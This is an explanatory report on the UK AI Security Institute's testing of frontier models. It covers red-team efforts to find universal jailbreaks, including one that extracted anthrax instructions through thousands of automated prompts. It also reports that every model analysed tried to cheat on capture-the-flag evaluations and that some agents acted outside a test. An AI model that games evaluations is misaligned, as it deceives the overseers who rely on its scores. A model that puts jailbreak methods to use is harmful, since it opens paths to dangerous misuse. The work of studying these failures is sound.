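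That silence is weak evidence, because the institute keeps much of its work private and can publish the rest well after a launch. Its post about GPT-6 Astra, which it had certainly tested before release, appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the model came out. With the same delay, a post about Anthropic's November models would have appeared on 4 December. The institute may well have kept its access in November, but the public record does not establish that it did.

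### Two permissions

Companies give the institute access voluntarily, and in 2024 MPs were worried about those that refused. By September 2026 the institute effectively needed the US government's permission as well, because American AI companies find it difficult to ignore a White House request. Anthropic had withdrawn its two best models in June after an export order, so it knew what the administration could do if a company refused a request.

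A British legal right of access would address only part of this. It could help with a reluctant company, but a company caught between a British demand and an American export ban would probably obey the country where it has its headquarters. In July, before the institute lost any access, Carnegie Endowment researchers had already written that it was not clear "whether and on what terms" Britain would be able to use the most advanced AI.

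Britain got the decision reversed quickly. It had a minister who could lobby the administration and a testing body whose work American companies found useful. Other governments have less to bargain with. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released its successor. The American reviewers may also be becoming less independent of politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which had changed its name by then, were informally answering to a White House office.

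A government with no access agreements can still test closed models after they go on sale, and open-weight models as soon as they are released. In 2026 the institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open-weight models would give that government a reasonable idea of what hackers can do with AI, but several months after the leading companies knew.

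## Testing whether safeguards hold

After a developer hands over a model, the institute's red team tries to get past its safeguards. A single bad answer could be luck, so the team looks for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many different forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work, Davies compared this to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. Consistency matters because building a weapon or breaking into a network takes many steps, and an attacker would need the model's help with more than one.

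### How a test runs

A test starts from a list of requests that the model should refuse. The developer may supply this list. OpenAI did so when the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model. Using the developer's list is a reasonable way to check whether the safeguards enforce the company's own policy, but it won't reveal dangerous requests that the company forgot to forbid.

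The attackers then have limited time to get past the safeguards, depending largely on when the developer gives them the model. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's private contractors received the model on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before its general release. The institute also tested the model, with help that outside attackers don't get. Its testers could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they could see immediately how the safeguards had labelled each message. This help lets testers find more faults in the time they have, but it also makes the safeguards look weaker than they would to someone with an ordinary account.

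Grading a jailbroken model's answers is harder than checking whether it refused, because a jailbreak can damage the model's abilities and make its answers useless. The AI Security Institute therefore looks for jailbreaks that produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5.6 provides an example. With blocking off, the model solved 83.6% of a set of cybersecurity tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With blocking on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after further fixes.

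The testers report the weaknesses they find, the developer tries to fix them, and the testers attack again. A fix may stop the exact method in the report but miss a close variant, so the second attack is necessary. The institute did not complete it for GPT-5.5 because the version OpenAI sent for checking had a configuration problem.

### The anthrax recipe and the six-hour attack

The New York Times profile describes a test in which four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions for making the mixture at home, according to The Star. In February 2026, the institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems,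 according to its blog. The test may have used this technique, but the newspaper did not identify the algorithm.

The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name and didn't report how long the attack took, whether the testers used the public product or a version with some protections switched off, or whether the company has fixed the fault. An ordinary customer who sent thousands of questions about anthrax might lose their account long before getting an answer.

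It is also unknown whether the instructions would have worked. The article doesn't mention any specialist checking them, and a chatbot can write a confident-sounding recipe containing a mistake that would make it fail. The *Trends Report* gives a similar warning about the AI Security Institute's own results, saying that a model's compliance may not indicate risk because compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The session therefore provides little evidence about how close a member of the public is to making anthrax, though it is good evidence that one chatbot's safeguards failed under a determined attack.

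The newspaper's profile also reported that the red team had recently got hacking tips out of "OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot" in about six hours. This was almost certainly GPT-5.5, released a month before the profile, because OpenAI reported that the institute had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak against that model's cyber safeguards. "Hacking tips" understates the result, since the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model used tools and carried out tasks itself.

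OpenAI did not publish the number of queries, the number of experts who shared the six hours, or whether the model's output would have worked against a real target. The final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI's outside contractors had found and verified, but the card does not record anyone confirming that they also blocked the institute's.

### Hours of expert effort

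Since the red team eventually gets through, the institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that gets a high rate of compliance with harmful requests. The *Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

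That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies's figures show how much results vary by model and type of harm. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours.

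| Model tested | Type of misuse | Effort to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | AI Security Institute |
| Later of the two, released six months on | Biological | More than 7 hours | AI Security Institute |
| One unnamed model | Biological | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same unnamed model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | Davies |
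| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI |

The two 2026 results don't extend the 40-fold trend, because they concern hacking rather than biology and come from one company. They do suggest that at least one developer's cyber safeguards now take hours to beat. The GPT-5.6 result also shows that a developer can test extensively and still miss jailbreaks. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in that model, and the institute's team, which had inside information, found others.

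The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, though they might be expected to recognise malicious requests more easily. It compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvement in resistance mainly to companies spending money on defences, such as separate programs that flag harmful conversations. If he is right, governments can't rely on safeguards improving as models become more capable, and a company that cuts its safety budget may see its safeguards weaken.

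Davies himself called hours of effort a "pretty rough metric". It counts only the expert's time, so an attack that runs on a computer overnight may look quick. It also depends on the expert's experience. A red team that has spent years on the same companies' products will have old attacks to adapt, so its times might fall even if the safeguards stayed the same. Davies said his team's attacks had become more sophisticated whenever the defenders made progress, so the institute's figures probably understate how much defences have improved.

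### "Every leading model"

The institute's testing supports the profile's claim that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The *Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks for every system tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* more cautiously states that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied between companies. The institute did not say how many of the systems in the *Trends Report* its red team had attacked.

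The profile names Claude and Gemini. There is some separate support for Claude, because Davies described finding and helping to fix attacks on the classifiers that monitor its conversations. He did not mention Gemini by name, but he said his team had worked with most of the leading companies.

"Major" is the weaker part of the claim. A model that fell in 10 minutes to a publicly available attack clearly had a major gap, but the same label of failure applies to a much better defended model that took specialists seven hours to break. If every model fails, buyers and ministers can't use a pass-or-fail result to judge which one is safer, so the time needed to break each model is more useful. The companies don't expect their models to pass. OpenAI wrote that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aimed to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

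Even what counts as a failure is open to dispute. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, the company replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic explained that when Fable 5's classifiers flag a cyber request, the request goes to a weaker model. Getting an answer therefore doesn't prove that the hacker reached the more capable one. Anthropic later published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and OpenAI was also working with industry partners on a common rating system, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A shared scale would make it easier to check whether a jailbreak is "major", though it would be better if the companies didn't draw it up alone.

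GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, might be the first exception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which were that it unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model's abilities largely intact. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks on software, and it added protections against them. The institute tested Astra before its release, but the card's account of jailbreak testing includes no result from the institute, so there is no public evidence on whether the institute's unbroken record continued.

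### What the developers changed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the repair work. In May 2025 the institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The two teams met about once a week until the products came out in July and August, and OpenAI built special configurations so the testers could follow up on their findings.

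Some of the institute's vulnerability reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering or policy enforcement, and others led it to retrain the classifiers. In one set of faults, harmful material could pass into or out of the product without triggering the moderation system, so even a perfect classifier would not have caught it. Testers who examined only the model would have missed these faults, which is a good argument for attacking the whole product.

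OpenAI said that it had "triaged" the reports of these vulnerabilities, meaning that it had assessed and prioritised them. It gave examples of fixes but did not say that it had fixed every vulnerability, or when it made the fixes. It also reported the institute's view that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. CEPA, a think tank, went further and wrote that OpenAI fixed all of the vulnerabilities before it released GPT-5.

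The institute and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing with GPT-5.6, and the institute found universal jailbreaks in each. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. Ordinary software flaws can be easier to fix. When CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to language, and because users can phrase a request in so many ways, blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

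OpenAI estimated that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6's largest version blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards, but acknowledged that they would also get in the way of some harmless work. For Astra, the company put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. The gap may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI designed at least some of its jailbreak tests to defeat the older models. OpenAI also used contractors and automated attackers, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from the institute.

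Anthropic has published less about individual repairs. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into continuing tests. Ticong wrote that the findings informed changes to the company's defences. Both companies published their accounts voluntarily and chose what to include. AISI endorsed the accounts on its blog the day they came out, which is some reassurance, but a company is unlikely to disclose the faults it decided not to fix.

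### Whether more effort means more protection

Seven hours is less than one working day for a specialist. A foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could spend many times that long on an attack, so the rise from 10 minutes would hardly hinder them. The increase matters more for people without the skills. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, and many would presumably give up.

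An attack that takes longer to develop also gives the company more chance to notice it. Towards the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal attack on OpenAI's full system set off many moderation flags, and OpenAI argued that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. OpenAI had turned off its banning system for the institute's testers, so the hours they spent don't show how much bans would hinder an attacker, who could open new accounts.

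However, only the first attacker has to develop the jailbreak. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it, as the 10-minute result in the *Trends Report* illustrates. A high figure for effort therefore means much more when the developer finds and blocks new jailbreaks quickly.

An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If two models are equally able to help with a crime, but one takes five hours to jailbreak and the other 30 minutes, the first model's better defences won't stop an attacker who knows about the second. Davies thought that developers were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents. The institute therefore defends safeguards as a way to delay attackers. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders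 know that a dangerous ability exists but most attackers can't yet use it. The delay is valuable only if governments and companies use it to repair software or prepare for disease outbreaks.

### Models that anyone can download

The buffer lasts only until an open-weight model with the same ability appears, which for hacking now takes only months. Finding weaknesses, fixing them and retesting doesn't work for such a model. Its developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can cheaply remove that training and switch off any monitoring program that came with the model. The developer has no user account to ban, and if testers find a weakness after release, it can't repair the copies already downloaded.

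A refusal test on an open-weight model only measures how it behaves for people who leave its safeguards in place, and the institute is worried about people who remove them. The risk from these models depends on what they can do without safeguards. A developer could still keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models of proteins, but that a user might undo it by fine-tuning the model.

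## Measuring what models can do in cyberattacks

The institute's testers want a model with its safeguards off when they measure hacking ability. They give it software tools, let it work as an agent (a model that takes its own actions over many steps) and have it attack computers built for the test. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The institute considers the sandbox critical because the commands come directly from the model being tested.

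In 2023 the tests consisted of asking a chatbot questions. AISI has since built harder tests several times to keep up with the models, and in spring 2026 the best models again came close to the top of the scale.

### Challenges with a known answer

The simplest test still in use is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated system that contains a weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to retrieve the string. A program can mark the result by checking whether the string matches, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer, as they would with instructions for producing anthrax.

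The institute sorts its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 it uses to compare models over time, 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time when given up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.

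A model can also get a flag without solving the challenge, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software until it leaks the answer. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in its analysis tried something of this kind. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI staff review the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and to their knowledge no successful cheat has inflated one. This is a sensible precaution, but it is slow and can't rule out cheats that the reviewers missed.

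### Grading tasks by human time

A success rate depends on which challenges are in the set, so the institute also expresses results in human time. It assigns each challenge the time a security expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

The measure is useful for tracking a trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes how the institute revised its estimate. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task the best models could manage was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If the best models could manage 16-minute tasks, after a year they would manage 45-minute tasks at the slower rate and tasks of about an hour and a half at the faster one. The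 February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's separate data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, and the method largely stopped working. The longest challenge in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once the testers lifted the limit of 2.5 million tokens. The challenges were too easy to find the upper limit of either model's ability, so neither has a reliable time horizon.

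The human times are also less reliable than they look. Experts made timed attempts at a little over a third of the challenges, and the times for the rest are estimates. The institute acknowledges that it has only a few human timings for the six longest challenges, which now matter most.

### The 32-step corporate network

An intruder in a real company has to combine many skills over hours or days, moving from one machine to the next. The institute built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can do this. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance and ending with control of the whole network.

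TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints on a largely sequential path. The testers count how many steps the model completes and average this over several attempts. A model that gets through half the attack therefore scores 16 rather than zero. But the score can greatly understate a model's ability, because failing one step can keep it from reaching later ones. A model that can't do the twelfth step would probably score 11, even if it could do the other 31. The steps may also differ in difficulty, so completing 22 isn't necessarily twice as good as completing 11.

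The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works without human help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the institute, reports that testers told the model whether it had completed the attack, but not whether it had made partial progress. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. That total includes everything the model reads, so it uses much of its allowance rereading its own earlier work. At list prices, a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85.

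In the comparison AISI published in April 2026, the number and length of attempts varied by model. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's Codex models each had five at that length, plus ten or 15 shorter ones. The oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, each had ten attempts, all limited to 10 million tokens.

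The most recent range scores for leading American models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test of a Chinese model in July. The two agencies did not name the American models and included their scores for comparison.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts that finished | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
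| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Below 16 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Shown only on a chart | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | Shown only on a chart | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Most capable US models (July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap between three and six is weak evidence by itself. The rise in average steps from Opus 4.6 to the July models is much too large to dismiss as chance.

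The New York Times profile, as published in The Star, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete this attack "much more quickly" than the 20 hours a skilled hacker would usually take. The 20 hours is the institute's estimate, but its April and May posts measure the models' progress in tokens, not hours. The models may well have been faster, but the institute reported only that they could complete the attack and that, at the time of the profile, they did so in three to six out of ten attempts.

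### The Mythos evaluation

The institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The evaluation combined the flag challenges with two ranges, and Mythos was the first model to complete "The Last Ones".

Mythos's average of 22 steps was raised by the three attempts in which it completed every step. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten attempts. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6, the previous best model.

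Mythos failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show Mythos was bad at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network and never reached them.

The institute also cautioned that the ranges were easy. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

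The April evaluation, which security experts cited widely, had another limitation that emerged only later. The institute had tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through the model's development. In May it reported on a newer one, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Anthropic had given this newer checkpoint to its partners, so the April evaluation understated the abilities of the version that companies were using.

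### Whether Mythos was overhyped

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together: finding weaknesses in software and developing ways to exploit known ones.

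For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered Mythos much better. It said others saw no difference because several early comparisons used the weaker checkpoint or benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum.

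The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as Anthropic's partners began using Mythos. But Anthropic was also offering those partners up to $100 million in credits. Spending that much on looking for flaws will turn up more of them, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought that in practice Mythos probably raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered, which would still save people a lot of checking.

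The review is a good check on Anthropic's marketing but a poor one on the institute, because its index includes the institute's own flag challenges and ranges. Epoch AI lists the ranges among the four tests that contributed most to the jump, and another of the four is Anthropic's own. The curl case is useful partly because it doesn't rely on tests built by the institute or Anthropic. Range builders always include a way through, but there was no guarantee that curl still had serious flaws for Mythos to find.

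### How far behind open-weight models are

The institute argues that strong safeguards on closed models give defenders time to prepare, and it has tried to measure how much time. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the question. It matched an open-weight model with the closed model that had the closest scores and counted the months between their releases.

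The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On the 70 flag challenges, with five attempts at each, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the gap between the two releases at 4.3 months. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, about the same as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. The institute based its estimate of four to seven months on these two comparisons.

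DeepSeek's V4-Pro fits that estimate less well. On the flag challenges, it was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on long attacks. The institute considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges, though a many-step attack is closer to what a criminal would want.

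The institute says the gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That figure comes from unpublished internal tests, so outsiders can't check whether the gap narrowed as much as it appears to have. The more recent estimate has better support, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used the American agency's own evaluations, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6.

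A lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on the flag challenges because it matched a model from February, before the jump in April. If no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview until January 2027, the lag would be nine months, even if open-weight models had improved steadily. The institute says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

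Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, averaged 17 steps on the range, one more than Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. But the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate benchmark of 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI. A month later, the gap may have been smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was so concerned about the hacking ability of GLM-5.3 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

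Attackers may also care about price. The same 100-million-token attempt cost $85 with Opus, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro's safeguards would do little to stop them, because the model refused only occasionally and the testers got past its refusals by asking again.

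### Inspect, and why shared software matters

The institute runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, a software toolkit it wrote and released for free in spring 2024. Inspect has ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving models tools, holding long conversations and marking answers, including by having another model mark them. It also records what the model does at each step.

Shared software matters because small choices about scoring can greatly change a result. A model with a 30% chance of finishing a cyber range on each attempt would score 30% under AISI's method, which averages over single attempts. OpenAI counts its own ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI, and the same model would pass 99.7% of the time under that rule. If both testers publish their Inspect files, readers can see which rule each used, and either tester can rerun the other's version.

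Testers using Inspect still have to choose the settings. McFadyen and colleagues used it to run several models with different settings. On a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved scores by about 12 percentage points on average. In the institute's flag challenges, all ten models they examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens, so a test with a low limit understates progress as well as ability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results for a range of limits instead of a single score, which would cost more but be much more informative.

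Other testers have adopted the toolkit. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and AISI says that other governments use it, though it doesn't name them. More than 240 people have contributed code. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, began in November 2024 with dozens of ready-made tests and now has more than 200. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* credits the collection to work with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute.

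On 18 June 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook, which explains what a testing body needs besides the tests. It covers isolating dangerous runs, tracking calls to companies' models and their cost, giving researchers a place to work, and running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. AISI describes it as help for organisations "building their own AISI". It is probably the institute's most directly reusable work for a government starting from nothing, since anyone can download it without an access agreement. It doesn't include the institute's private challenges, which would lose much of their value if developers could train models on them.

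### Defended networks

Success on a cyber range shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack when there is a way through and nobody is trying to stop it. Some real targets meet those conditions, since many small organisations have old software and no one watching the network, but a bank with a security team does not. A model can also start again after a failed attempt on the range, losing only computing time, while the first failure on a monitored network might expose the intruder and close the way in.

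Some evidence suggests that models are clumsy at avoiding detection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a remark by the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agency said this in March 2026, before Mythos. On *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa laboratory that includes some defences, models could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied a lot between runs and they left warning signs when defences were active.

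The obvious answer is to add defenders to the cyber range. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that this has become necessary because models have outgrown the simpler settings. They also point out that adding defenders costs much more and that the result will depend on how good those defenders are. Beating a weak security team doesn't show that a model would beat a strong one, so testers would need to standardise the defence as carefully as the attack.

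The institute said in April that it would build defended ranges, with monitoring and live incident response. Over the summer it compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. This was the exercise in which some agents acted outside the test. As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no results from a defended range and no score on "The Last Ones" for any model released in the autumn, including GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested before release.

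For those models, the public has to rely mainly on what the developers and their contractors report. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in many "well-protected" systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody directing it step by step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the security company Irregular, agreed that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two accounts are compatible if "well-protected" means something less than "fully hardened", but neither phrase has an agreed definition. In Irregular's evaluation, Astra scored 52% on evading detection, barely above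 the 51% scored by OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

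## Studies with people: laboratory work and persuasion

A program can mark most of the institute's hacking challenges, but the institute has to recruit people to measure some dangers, because they depend on what a person does after reading the model's answer. For example, a chatbot's contribution to a biological weapon would depend on whether somebody could follow its advice in a laboratory. Similarly, an argument is persuasive only if it changes somebody's mind.

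### A group with the model and a group without

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Suppose testers randomly split 200 people with no laboratory training into two equal groups, one with a model and the internet and the other with only the internet. If 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second complete the task, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If the testers had given everyone the model, they might have credited it with every success, even though about a fifth of the people would have succeeded without it.

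Researchers often report uplift as an odds ratio, which makes it look larger. In this example, the odds of success are 30 to 70 with the model and 20 to 80 without it. The model multiplies the odds by 1.7 but raises the number of successes by only half.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI could consult scientific papers, suppliers' instructions and blogs, while the other group had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. Comparing ChatGPT with no help would have exaggerated its benefit, since any real attacker can search the web.

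Uplift studies are also useful for studying hacking, because testing a model alone doesn't show how much it would help a criminal with modest skills. In a trial commissioned by the institute and described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools.

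### Knowing and doing in the laboratory

In December 2025 the UK government announced that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach".

The claim about knowledge has good support from the institute's biology questions, on which the best model beat the experts by about 60%. On a matching set of chemistry questions, the experts scored 48% and the models' lead was smaller. The comparison is a little weaker because, according to the institute, people could count as experts without a doctorate, for example after four years in biosecurity policy. Someone from a policy job might well do worse than a working biologist on questions about laboratory technique.

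The models' lead was larger on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. On the biology questions of this kind, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. By mid-2025 a model had also beaten experts on questions that came with photographs. This matters for novices, who may not know how to describe what they are looking at.

The government's claim about laboratory work has much less published evidence behind it. The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

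The *Trends Report* does not give the number of participants or the share of each group that succeeded, so it is hard to tell how many more people succeeded with the model's help. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the figure implies that 34% of the AI group did, which is more than three times the share. If half of the internet group succeeded, it implies 82% of the AI group did, an increase of about two-thirds.

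Writing a protocol also doesn't show that someone can carry it out. The institute reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and described no comparison group. People who ask more questions may simply be more persistent, and persistence helps in a laboratory with or without AI. The phrase "out of reach" implies that the same people would have failed without the model, but the published evidence for that covers only writing protocols, not laboratory work.

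Active Site, a research group outside the institute, ran a more detailed trial of bench work with 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use AI models or the internet alone, then gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitated a virology procedure. The models came from several leading companies, which had turned off their safety classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

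In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, according to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. These percentages represent about four and five people, respectively.

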